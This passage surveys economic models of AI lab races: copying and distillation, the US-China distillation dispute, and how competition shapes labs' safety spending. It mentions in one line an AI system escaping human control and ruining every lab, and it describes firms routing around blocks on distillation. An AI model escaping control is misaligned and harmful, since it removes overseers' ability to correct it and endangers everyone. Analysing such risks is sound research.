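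In Piazza and Zheng's model, the leader stops doing research after its rival has given up, so little research happens until the lead wears away. In Steinmetz's model, the leader reduces its effort while the follower is still trying, which gives the follower a chance to catch up.

Patience also helps a follower if the race lasts long enough. If the leader in the short race at the start of this section took ten years on average to win instead of two, falling from one step behind to two would cut the follower's expected reward by 42% instead of 77%. As in the one-step model, impatience has the same effect as a shorter race. Athey and Schmutzler derived conditions under which leading firms invest more than lagging ones, but they likewise found that opposing forces can appear when firms are patient enough.

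### When effort does not peak at a tie

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, studied two firms in a race with no finish line and found that competition is generally not fiercest when they are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to put its lead out of its rival's reach. It also invests when behind, partly to regain the lead and partly to keep its rival from pulling ahead for good.

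A large lead can last, so the most valuable step may be the one that makes leadership secure, which can be some distance from a tie. Neither the one-step model nor the 2000 model lets a leader become that secure.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, report that in races without a fixed end, small changes in parameter values determine whether theory predicts continued competition or an entrenched leader. Total effort therefore may not always fall steadily as the gap between firms widens.

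### What would put an AI lab far behind

We can't judge from time alone whether a lab is far behind in the sense used in these models. A lab could be a year behind the leader and still have good reason to invest if customers pay for its cheaper or more specialised products. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing AI developers whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rivals'. A lagging firm therefore earns more with each improvement, so research can be profitable before the firm catches up.

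Discouragement is much more likely if the first lab to reach some capability would keep most of the profit. A lab three months behind could then count as far behind if the leader were two months from reaching that capability. Slow copying would add to the discouragement, because the follower would have to pay for every step itself. If published research or access to the leader's models let it catch up cheaply, the same gap would discourage it less.

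For the lab to give up, it would also need to have little hope of leapfrogging the leader. It would have a reason to continue if a new training method could put it in front, or if secrecy kept the leader from seeing it catch up in time to respond. Even without these advantages, it might take a larger risk before giving up.

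## How copying and openness change the race

A leading lab has trouble pulling away from a rival that can copy it cheaply. In the 2005 model of Aghion and colleagues, the copying rate h covers every way a follower can catch up without paying for its own research. In AI, h is higher because labs publish their methods, staff take what they know to new employers, and developers train models on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation.

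Faster copying has two opposing effects on innovation. It shortens leads, so tied firms try less hard to win one. But it also lets followers catch up sooner, so firms spend more time tied, and in the one-step model only tied firms improve on the industry's best technology.

### The best technology advances fastest at middling rates

Suppose competition is as tough as it can be (Δ = 1), so tied firms earn nothing. A leader earns π₁ = 0.5 a year, and firms do not discount the future. The formulas for effort become:

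n₀ = √(h² + 1) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 1) − h − n₀

The frontier, meaning the industry's best technology, advances once per cycle, when one of two tied firms pulls ahead. Its speed is therefore the firms' combined effort when tied, 2n₀, times the share of time they are tied.

| | h = 0 | h = 0.3 | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each tied firm | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Follower's own effort | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
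| Average length of a tie, in years | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.21 | 3.08 |
| Average length of a gap, in years | 2.41 | 1.86 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Share of time tied | 17% | 27% | 56% | 90% |
| Frontier advances a year | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Average research spending by the two firms together, a year | 0.243 | 0.168 | 0.097 | 0.024 |

With no copying, a follower takes almost two and a half years to catch up, and the frontier doesn't move during that time. Raising h from 0 to 1 shortens the average gap by 1.47 years and lengthens the average tie by only 0.71 years, so the frontier moves faster. At h = 1 the gap already lasts less than a year, so more copying can't shorten it much. Raising h from 1 to 3 shortens the gap by another 0.61 years but lengthens the tie by 1.87 years, because neither firm has much reason to break it.

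The frontier moves fastest when the copying rate, h, is about 0.95. It moves more slowly than it would with no copying only when h is above about 2.4, the rate at which a follower catches up in five months on average. These figures depend on the invented profit of 0.5, so they are not estimates for AI.

Copying discourages a tied firm exactly as impatience does, because the equation for the firm's effort contains the discount rate r and the copying rate h only as the sum r + h. A copying rate of 0.3 therefore has the same effect on its effort as adding 0.3 to the discount rate.

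Research spending falls at every step in the table, even where the frontier speeds up. At h = 1, the frontier advances 35% faster than with no copying, and the two firms spend 60% less. Part of the saving comes from followers, who get for free what they would otherwise have to rediscover. The rest comes from tied firms working more slowly, which costs less per advance.

The table also shows that how hard close rivals race depends on copying. At h = 3 the firms are level 90% of the time, but while level they spend about a twentieth of what level firms spend at h = 0.3. Copying can therefore produce a very close race in which neither firm tries hard. Comparisons between close and distant AI races need to account for why the close ones are close.

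### When leaders do research too

In the model where leaders can extend their lead without limit, Aghion and colleagues found that a little copying almost always raises growth, while a lot always lowers it. At the extreme, a firm loses its lead almost as soon as it gains it, so nobody pays for research and growth falls to zero.

The exceptions arise when competition is close to its toughest. If competition is perfect and innovation steps are not too large, even the first bit of copying can reduce growth. In the one-step formulas, by contrast, copying can help most when competition is toughest. It can speed up the frontier by up to 36% when Δ = 1 but by at most 4% under perfect collusion, because firms in tough competition are seldom tied without copying.

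The results probably differ because leaders in the one-step model do no research, so shortening their lead doesn't slow the frontier. When the gap can keep growing, the leader also advances the frontier, and copying discourages the leader's research as well. A tie then helps mainly by putting two firms at the frontier instead of one. Leading AI labs do keep doing research, so the gain shown in the table for moderate copying is probably too large for them.

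Two of the paper's extensions are relevant to AI. In one, catching up gets harder the further behind a firm is, so ties are rarer and copying is more likely to help growth. In the other, a follower can copy only what the leader has put into use, so a leader may shelve an innovation to keep its rival from studying it. Aghion and colleagues found that this can be profitable, though never for a firm whose latest innovation puts it just one step ahead. An AI lab that feared distillation could do something similar by keeping its best model for internal use, which would make its rivals look closer to it than they were.

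### Copying that depends on the size of the lead

So far every leader has faced the same copying rate. *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012) lets this rate vary with the size of the lead. In its version of the step-by-step model, patents expire at a rate set by policy, and once a patent expires the follower copies the leader for free.

Acemoglu and Akcigit argue against giving large leads the least protection from copying. A firm that is slightly ahead has a strong reason to press on if its small lead is insecure and a big one would be safe, but less reason if a big lead is easy to copy. They attribute to Aghion and colleagues the conjecture that large leads should be protected least, because distant leaders do little research and a tie would get them working again.

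They tested the idea by computer, with each step raising productivity by 5%. With patents that never expire, the economy grows by 1.86% a year. No single expiry rate for all leads does better. That fits the exceptions Aghion and colleagues found, since firms here sell identical products and earn nothing when tied. When the rate can depend on the size of the lead, the best policy lets a one-step lead expire after about 17 months on average and a two-step lead after about twelve and a half years, and protects larger leads permanently. Growth rises to 2.04% a year, with a smaller share of the workforce in research.

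| | Patents never expire | Protection grows with the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of a leader one step ahead | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Effort of each tied firm | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Own effort of a follower one step behind | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Rate at which that follower copies for free | 0 | 0.71 |
| Share of industries tied | 24% | 46% |

Under the policy, leaders with small leads invest more in research, while tied firms and followers invest less. Followers still catch up far more often, because they copy about six times as often as they succeed through their own research. Growth rises because leaders contribute more and because almost half of all industries now have two tied firms working at the frontier.

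Followers in that version close any gap with one success. Acemoglu and Akcigit also tried a version in which followers catch up one step at a time. With patents that last 50 years on average, only 2% of industries in this version are tied. The best uniform policy cuts the average patent life to nine years, which raises the tied share to 16% but lowers growth from 2.5% to 2.3%. Consumers still gain, because tighter competition lowers prices. Protection that grows with the lead brings growth back to 2.5% and raises the tied share to 30%.

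Leaders would not arrange such sharing. In the version with slow catch-up, a leader loses more by licensing its technology than the follower gains, so no fee would benefit both. Copying has to come from policy or from leaks the leader cannot stop.

A lab far behind can learn much more by distilling a leader's model than a lab that is almost level can, so distillation may erode large leads most easily. That would be roughly the reverse of the best policy, because in Acemoglu and Akcigit's model, making large leads easier to erode weakens the incentive to build them.

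### Publishing everything at once

Growth models leave out any danger from the research itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies labs that compete for a commercial prize while a disaster at any lab would destroy every lab's payoff. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Gan shows that if every lab immediately published every finding that improves capability, the labs would slow to the pace that maximises their total payoff.

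Publication removes two reasons to hurry. All the labs now work from one shared frontier, so a lab can't get ahead of the others or improve its chance of winning the prize by moving faster.

The other reason is that sharing findings gives each lab the same choice between time and danger that the labs face together. Suppose three labs have separate frontiers. A lab that speeds up gets all the time it saves but ignores the extra risk of disaster it imposes on the other two. Once findings are shared, its research brings the goal closer for all three labs and raises the danger for all three in the same proportion. In Gan's notation, V is the reduction in cumulative danger from one more month of delay, r is the monthly discount rate and N is the number of labs. Labs with separate frontiers and no contest for the prize stop slowing down when V = Nr, while labs with a shared frontier keep slowing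 down until V = r.

In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each lab kept its own frontier, they would put in 0.33%. With full publication, the average would fall to 0.06%, the same share as if the labs coordinated.

In the growth model, very fast copying stops research because firms cannot earn anything from an innovation. Gan's labs keep going slowly because each still wants to reach the final payoff sooner. Gan also assumes that contributing to the shared frontier requires no spending by a lab and affects it only through timing and danger. If research were expensive, each lab would prefer to let the others pay for it, and all of them might go slower than the coordinated pace.

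### Why delayed or partial openness is different

Gan names three ways real releases fall short of full publication: labs release findings after a lag, they keep some research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals.

A lag gives the publishing lab a head start that lasts as long as the lag does. In Gan's calibration, a lab that is six months ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 44% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. With a one-month lead, its chance is 35%. A short lag therefore gives labs much less incentive to race than a long one, but any lag restores some of that incentive.

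Based on the growth model, a lag before publication could even speed up the frontier. Immediate publication corresponds to an infinite copying rate, h, while h = 1 means that a rival needs a year on average to copy an advance. In the worked example, that moderate rate produced faster progress than no copying at all. A lead lasted long enough to be worth winning, but the winner soon had to compete again.

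Jo and Kim (2024), in *Competition, Firm Innovation, and Growth under Imperfect Technology Spillovers*, found a further reason to expect this. In their model, a rival trying to enter a firm's market can learn only the previous period's technology, so a firm that has just improved its product is a step ahead of anything its rivals can copy. When competition gets tougher, such firms work harder on their existing products to stay ahead, while firms without an advantage do less. Without the delay in copying, firms would have no lead to defend. The extra effort does not necessarily raise total innovation, because it also deters rivals from entering. In Jo and Kim's calibration to American manufacturing, total research falls relative to sales.

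Private research also weakens the result. A lab that publishes most of its findings but withholds the most valuable ones can still get ahead, and it can use everything its rivals publish to do so. Disclosing only how much computing power labs spend on safety doesn't help enough either. Gan treats that as a separate policy because it leaves every capability finding secret.

The third gap, foreign rivals, is outside Gan's model. Labs in one country might slow down together after agreeing to publish, while labs abroad read the findings, share none of their own and keep racing. Gan notes that publishing only among domestic labs would require some limit on foreign access.

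### The dispute over Chinese distillation

The United States and China are already disputing foreign access. Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters article based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They used a second OpenAI model to translate, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages, and trained an Alibaba model on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

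In September 2026 three American security agencies alleged copying on a far larger scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. They call this the "core" of the companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They also say the companies switch automatically to another route when an American lab blocks them. The copying rate therefore depends partly on how well leaders block copying and how well followers get around the blocks, although the race models assume it is fixed.

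People close to the dispute disagree about how much copying has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

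In the model, a follower catches up at the rate n + h, where n comes from its own research and h from copying. A narrowing gap shows only the sum. The American official thinks most of the catching up comes from copying, while the two people familiar with the developers give more weight to research. Either view could be right. The agencies have much stronger evidence that copying is widespread than anyone has about how much of the catching up it explains.

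Distillation also differs from copying in the economic models, where a follower that copies ends up exactly level with the leader. AsiaOne reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything the leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips. A lab that relies on it may get close to the frontier but stay slightly behind. Leaders would then earn less from their lead, which discourages research, and there would be no ties to offset this as there are in the growth model.

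The Shanghai researchers cautioned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. Their warning matches the fall in followers' own effort in the worked example. But the dependence goes both ways, since Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, which anyone can download.

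If American labs managed to stop distillation, Chinese labs would probably lose only part of the speed that copying had given them. In the worked example, the follower catches up at a total rate of 0.54, with 0.3 from copying and 0.24 from its own effort. When copying ends, the follower raises its own effort to 0.41, so the total rate falls only to 0.41. A real lab could respond this way only if it had the chips to do the extra research, and American export controls are meant to deny Chinese labs those chips.

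## Adding safety spending to the growth model

The 2005 growth model of Aghion and colleagues predicts how hard a lab works on research, but a lab that does more research could spend either more or less on safety. To predict safety spending, we have to add an assumption about what the lab gains and gives up by spending on safety.

A growth model could assume that safety work slows research, that it is a quality customers pay for, or that it protects the lab's future profits from an accident. These assumptions lead to different predictions about close rivals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) allows for the first two. Safer designs can reduce performance, but safety is also an aspect of performance, and sometimes one design improves both. For example, models that reason in writing before they answer perform better and are easier to oversee.

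### When safety slows research

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual argument that competition leads to a race to the bottom on safety. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, the others match it, and all of them end up with less safety than they would like and about the same positions in the race.

The following illustration, which adds this idea to the growth model, is the author's own and appears in none of the papers. A lab chooses an amount of safety work, s, and each unit of it lowers the lab's rate of innovation by one unit. An extra unit brings the lab a benefit of b/s, so early precautions are worth more to it than later ones. It also costs the lab the value of the next step, because the lab becomes less likely to take that step. The lab adds safety until the two are equal:

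b/s = value of the next step

In the growth model, research effort equals the value of the next step. Safety is therefore inversely proportional to effort. With the earlier values (π₁ = 0.5, h = 0.3 and no discounting), the results are:

| | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied lab's research effort | 0.47 | 0.74 | +59% |
| Tied lab's safety | 2.14b | 1.34b | −37% |
| Follower's research effort | 0.38 | 0.24 | −37% |
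| Follower's safety | 2.66b | 4.20b | +58% |

Tougher competition makes a tied lab less careful because the lab loses more with each month of delay. But it makes a follower more careful because the follower has less to gain by hurrying.

The calculation assumes that the benefit b is the same for tied labs and followers and does not change with competition. It also holds fixed the profits from leading, the copying rate and the cost of research, and assumes b is small enough that safety work does not noticeably change what each position is worth. The percentages also depend on the benefit curve. If the benefit of an extra unit were b/s² instead, the tied lab's safety would fall by 21% and the follower's would rise by 26%. The tied lab's safety falls and the follower's rises for any curve with diminishing returns.

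To compare close and distant races, we read down the columns instead of across them. A tied lab does 20% less safety work than a follower when competition is weakest and 68% less when it is toughest. The leader in the one-step model does no research, so safety work doesn't slow it down and it would be the most careful of the three. Real leading labs keep doing research, but a separate model supports the same ranking. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), reports that safety tends to be higher when one competitor has an overwhelming advantage and lower when competitors are evenly matched.

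The composition effect complicates the prediction for the whole industry. As competition gets tougher, ties become rarer and careful followers more common, so the time-averaged safety of a lab doing research rises by 41%. But only tied labs advance the industry's best technology, and they cut their safety by 37%. This higher average is misleading if the danger comes mainly from new capabilities.

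The prediction for tied labs also depends on the growth model being right about their research. Ioannou, Makris and Ornaghi (2021) model tougher competition as closer substitution between two firms' products. In their model, the follower always does less research as competition gets tougher, but tied firms may do more or less, depending on how productive research is. If tied labs did less research as competition got tougher, then by the same reasoning they would be more careful.

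### When customers pay for safety

If customers prefer safer products, a tied lab can escape competition by making its model safer. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) analyze this effect for products that pollute less in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, using the same measure of competition, Δ, and again two firms in each industry.

In their model, customers will pay more for a cleaner product. Suppose an innovation halves the harm each unit does, and customers would pay twice as much for the improved product. The innovator can then charge up to twice its rival's lowest price and still win every customer, so half its revenue is profit. More generally, its profit as a share of revenue is 1 − 2^(−δ), where δ is the strength of customers' concern. If customers would pay only 15% more for half the harm, profit is 13% of revenue.

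A firm's chance of innovating is Δ times this profit, divided by a measure of research costs. Tougher competition therefore raises that chance, and the effect is larger when customers care more about the harm. Moving from the weakest to the toughest competition raises the chance almost four times as much with the customers who would pay double as with those who would pay 15% more. If customers don't care about the harm, competition has no effect on the chance of innovating.

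This model has no followers to discourage, because both firms start each period tied and only one of them gets a chance to do research. We can bring followers back by returning to the 2005 model and treating each step as an improvement in safety instead of a cut in costs, which leaves the formulas unchanged. As Δ goes from 0.5 to 1, a tied lab's safety research rises by 59% and a follower's falls by 37%. Both changes run in the opposite direction from those in the illustration where safety slows research.

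Tough competition can make products safer and still increase total harm, because it also lowers prices and customers buy more. In the case where customers would pay double and research costs 1, tough competition raises the chance of a safer product from 25% to 50%. Total harm still rises by 43%, because firms whose research fails now charge half as much and sell twice as many units. If research cost 45% less, enough firms would succeed for total harm to fall by 18%. A lab could likewise make its model safer per use but cause more accidents overall.

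*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies demand for safety in the AI industry. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model lowers the firms' costs, but they lose reputation or pay fines when it gives bad advice. The provider chooses how much safety data to train on, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete.

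Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The firm counts that business as a gain, but for the industry it is partly a transfer. Suppose two firms' products score 0.9 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and avoidable accident costs halve each time the amount of safety data doubles. Under Tsoy's formulas, each firm then invests 35% more in safety than would maximise industry profit.

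This result compares firms that compete with the same firms choosing their investments together, so it does not prove that tougher competition makes firms safer. As the products become closer substitutes, each firm's investment falls by 8% until substitutability reaches two thirds on its scale, then rises by 3% as the products become almost identical. Tougher competition gives a firm more reason to outdo its rival, but it also shrinks the profits that safety would protect or increase. The first effect outweighs the second only when the products are already close substitutes.

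Most of the large AI labs resemble the provider more than the travel agencies, and Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the value its safety work has for the firms. If it gets half the gain from each deal, and a hundred of its general examples are as useful as ten of a firm's own, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. As long as the firms do some training themselves, they make up the shortfall, but at a higher total cost.

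Tsoy also considers several competing providers. A travel agency that could switch to another provider pays a lower fee, but nobody's safety investment changes, because each provider still collects the same share of any improvement it makes. Rivalry between labs would then have no effect on safety. This result requires some cost of switching, because without one the providers would undercut each other until they earned nothing and left the market.

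The analysis covers everyday errors such as toxic answers and unqualified advice. It excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety data does not make the AI model less useful. Customers have a clear reason to pay for fewer everyday errors, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), labs have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, though fierce competition may distort that motive. For dangers that customers cannot see, regulation would probably have to provide most of the motive.

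### When safety protects future profits

Even a lab whose customers ignore safety may want to avoid an accident that would put it out of business. How much it will spend to avoid one depends on the value of its business, which tough competition has already reduced.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) made this argument about banks in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. A bank can make sound loans or gamble on loans that pay more if they succeed but leave depositors or their insurers with the losses if they fail. A bank whose gamble fails loses its franchise value, which is what its expected future profits are worth today. Competition erodes those profits, so the bank has less to lose and is more likely to gamble.

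The growth model's value equations show how much each lab would lose. Suppose a leader earns $500 million a year, the copying rate is 0.3 and labs discount the future at a rate of 0.3 a year. (Without discounting, the value of a lab that never closes would be infinite.)

| | Value at Δ = 0.5, $ million | Value at Δ = 1, $ million | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1,030 | 855 | 17% |
| Tied lab | 702 | 289 | 59% |
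| Follower | 418 | 158 | 62% |

Suppose a lab can earn an extra $20 million by skipping a safety test, but skipping it carries a 5% chance of an accident that closes the lab. The test is worth doing only if the lab's future is worth more than $400 million. All three labs run the test under the weakest competition, but only the leader does under the toughest.

If safety spending is proportional to a lab's value, tied labs spend more than followers but less than leaders. Whether a close race is less safe on average depends on how intense competition is. Two tied labs spend 3% less in total than a leader and a follower when competition is weakest, and 43% less when it is strongest.

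An accident might set a lab back one step instead of destroying its whole business. In the model, a tied lab that drops one step behind loses $284 million under the weakest competition and $130 million under the toughest, because staying tied is worth less when competition is tough. A leader that drops back to a tie loses $327 million under the weakest competition and $566 million under the toughest. As competition gets tougher, fear of losing ground should therefore make leaders more careful and tied labs less careful. The result for tied labs contrasts with the view, sometimes held, that they will be careful because each fears losing its customers to the other.

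Some evidence for the mechanism comes from banking. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition had lowered the value of American banks' charters and so led them to take more risk. Hellmann and colleagues report that he directly linked reforms that increased competition to falling charter values and more bank failures in the 1980s.

But a lab with thin margins could also become more careful, because a small loss might now put it out of business. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, banks respond to thinner margins by choosing safer loans, but competition still makes them less stable because the direct effect of thinner margins outweighs the added caution. A lab funded by patient investors would have less reason for such caution, since it could survive a small loss.

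A lab's own value also leaves out the harm an accident would do to others. In models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where one disaster ends every firm's profits, this includes harm to the lab's rivals.

Safety may both slow research and protect the lab's future profits. The earlier illustration of slower research kept the benefit b fixed, but with both effects b should shrink in proportion to the lab's value. At a discount rate of 0.3, a tied lab's safety then falls by 76% as competition goes from weakest to toughest, and a follower's falls by 17%. With b fixed, the follower's safety would more than double at the same discount rate. The prediction that tough competition makes followers more careful is fragile because it assumes a follower still cares as much about accidents after losing most of its value.

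### Level, share and adequacy

The 37% fall in a tied lab's safety is a fall in the speed the lab gives up. Because its research speeds up at the same time, the speed it gives up falls by 60% as a share of its research effort. The expected monetary value it gives up stays the same, because the speed lost multiplied by the value of the next step always equals b. The lab gets less safety for the same sacrifice because delay now costs more.

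All three measures are useful, so it matters which one people mean by a safety budget. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* defines the budget as how much usefulness a developer gives up for safety, and suggests speed as one measure of usefulness. A precaution might, for example, reduce usefulness as much as slowing all the developer's work by 20%. On this view, if extra capability brings diminishing returns, a more powerful developer will give up more usefulness for safety. The same essay warns that a developer under outside pressure may choose precautions that satisfy its critics instead of those that reduce the most risk. Two labs with equal budgets could therefore differ greatly in safety.

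A lab's safety budget can grow and still become less adequate. Suppose a tied lab always spends a tenth as much on safety as on research. In the growth model, its research spending rises about 2.5-fold as competition goes from weakest to toughest, so its safety spending does too. But research also goes 59% faster, so whether the lab is safer depends on how quickly the extra money produces safety knowledge.

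*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, makes the output of safety research depend on its share of computing power. Half of normal progress in safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share, so quadrupling the share speeds up safety learning by only half. With an unchanged share, our tied lab would learn about safety no faster than before while its capabilities advanced 59% faster, so each research step would come with 37% less new safety knowledge. If we more generously apply the same curve to the amount of money spent, safety learning speeds up by 29%, but each step still comes with 19% less new knowledge.

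The generous version may be closer to the truth, because more computing power presumably helps some safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also assumes that the output of a given safety share does not grow with a lab's total computing power, but shows that one of its results changes if output grows somewhat with it. The paper distinguishes the safety share from the ratio of safety to customer service. The two can move in opposite directions. If a lab shifted its computing power from 10% safety, 40% customers and 50% research to 8%, 20% and 72%, the safety share would fall, but the ratio of safety to customer service would rise from a quarter to two fifths.

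Faster research can also be dangerous in itself. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the risk of catastrophe at any moment depends on how capable the models are, how fast their capability is growing and how much safety knowledge has accumulated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if labs replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses an even stricter measure of whether safety is adequate, which is the distance between the best model's capability and a safety threshold. That threshold rises at a fixed speed, so no amount of spending by a lab can make up for going faster.

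More wealth could instead reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that a richer society is willing to pay more for safety, and that some technological growth therefore usually reduces total risk. Their argument concerns a planner who cares about the whole society, and a lab in a race is not such a planner. It also depends on how well safety spending works. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* examines a formula in which risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is ordinary production and H is production of safety. If both double, safety's share is unchanged, but risk rises whenever ε is larger than β. With ε = 1 and β = 0.5, it rises by 41%.

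A safety breakthrough does not necessarily make labs safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which companies respond to cheaper safety by building more capable and riskier systems, and competition can cancel the whole safety gain. Risk still falls for a company already near the highest performance it can afford, because it cannot easily turn the improvement into more performance.

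### Working less and gambling more

A discouraged follower may do little research and still take large risks. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that, in its model of a two-stage race, the leader invests more than the follower, but the follower is more likely to choose the riskier line of research. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses a safe technology and the laggard chooses a risky one because it has nothing to lose.

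The tug-of-war for $100 million, in which the winner must get three steps ahead, shows why. Suppose a lab can skip a safety test once. Skipping it is equally likely to move the lab one step forward, because it releases early, or one step back, because of an accident.

| Position | Research effort | Expected reward without the gamble, $ million | Expected reward with it, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
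| Two steps behind | 0.04 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| One step behind | 0.16 | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| Tied | 0.32 | 20.4 | 28.4 |
| One step ahead | 0.32 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Two steps ahead | 0.16 | 84.1 | 76.1 |

A lab one step behind spends only a quarter as much on research as a tied lab, but skipping the test more than doubles its expected reward. It would gain about $16 million by catching up and lose only $4 million by falling another step behind. A lab two steps ahead has more to lose than to gain, so it runs the test.

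In this example, tied labs gain the most from the gamble in dollars, about $8 million, so desperate followers aren't the only ones who cut corners. Cabral and Anderson reach a similar result for a continuous race in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*. Patient competitors play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a simple condition, both also take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

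These results are about risk to a lab's position in the race, so they apply to safety only if cutting corners might speed up the lab's work and the lab bears little of the harm from an accident. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests the prediction about followers by having paired participants choose between safe and unsafe development.

A discouraged follower could also become more careful in its routine work, as the illustration with slower research predicts, but then skip one important test when it sees a chance to catch up. Someone looking only at its average safety spending would miss the skipped test.

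### What each assumption predicts

The percentages below show how safety changes as competition goes from weakest to toughest. They come from examples with invented profits, so only their signs could carry over to AI labs. The last column instead compares close and distant rivals at a fixed intensity of competition.

| Assumption about safety | Tied lab | Follower | Tied lab compared with a follower |
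|---|---|---|---|
| It slows research, and its benefit is fixed | Falls by 37% | Rises by 58% | Less safety |
| Customers pay for it, and each step in the growth model is a safety improvement | Rises by 59% | Falls by 37% | More safety |
| Customers pay for it, and firms using AI sell imperfect substitutes (Tsoy) | Falls by 8%, then rises by 3% | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Customers pay for it, and several AI providers compete (Tsoy) | No change from adding rivals | Not modelled | Not modelled |
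| It protects the lab's whole future business | Falls by 59% | Falls by 62% | More than a follower, less than a leader |
| It protects the lab from dropping back one step | Falls by 54% | No incentive at any intensity | More than a follower, less than a leader |
| It slows research and protects the lab's whole future business | Falls by 76% | Falls by 17% | More under weak competition, less under tough competition |
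| Skipping a test may win or lose one step | Not derived | Not derived | Tied lab gains more in dollars by gambling, follower gains more in proportion |

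## Models of AI races in which a disaster hits every lab

One lab's AI system could escape human control and ruin every lab, however careful the others had been. The examples behind that table leave out this shared disaster risk.

Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Suppose three labs are tied in the race and worth $10 billion each. One of them can gain $200 million by releasing a model early, but this adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out all three. The added risk costs that lab $100 million on average, so it releases early. But the risk costs the three labs $300 million in total, which is more than the $200 million gained.

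The split changes when the labs are unequal. If the leader is worth $20 billion and two followers are worth $5 billion each, the same 1% costs the leader $200 million and each follower $50 million. The leader no longer gains from an early release, while a follower gains more than it would if the labs were equal.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this line of research in 2016 with a model in which AI developers decide only once how much safety to give up for speed. The models that economists published in 2026 give conflicting predictions about what close rivals do.

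### Splitting a fixed budget between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

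They find that when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and less to safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when their number is below a critical level, but that above this level they expect to lose and race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

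A small example, which is not in the paper, reproduces both results. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of everything the labs spend on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a disaster equals the fraction of its budget that the winner spent on speed. A safe win is worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every lab $50 billion. With N equal labs, each does best to spend this fraction of its budget on speed:

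(N − 1)/(2.5N − 1)

| Number of labs | Fraction spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected result for each lab, $ billion | Expected result for a lab that drops out, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | +25.0 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 31% | +7.7 | −15.4 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 | −16.7 |
| 5 | 35% | −4.3 | −17.4 |

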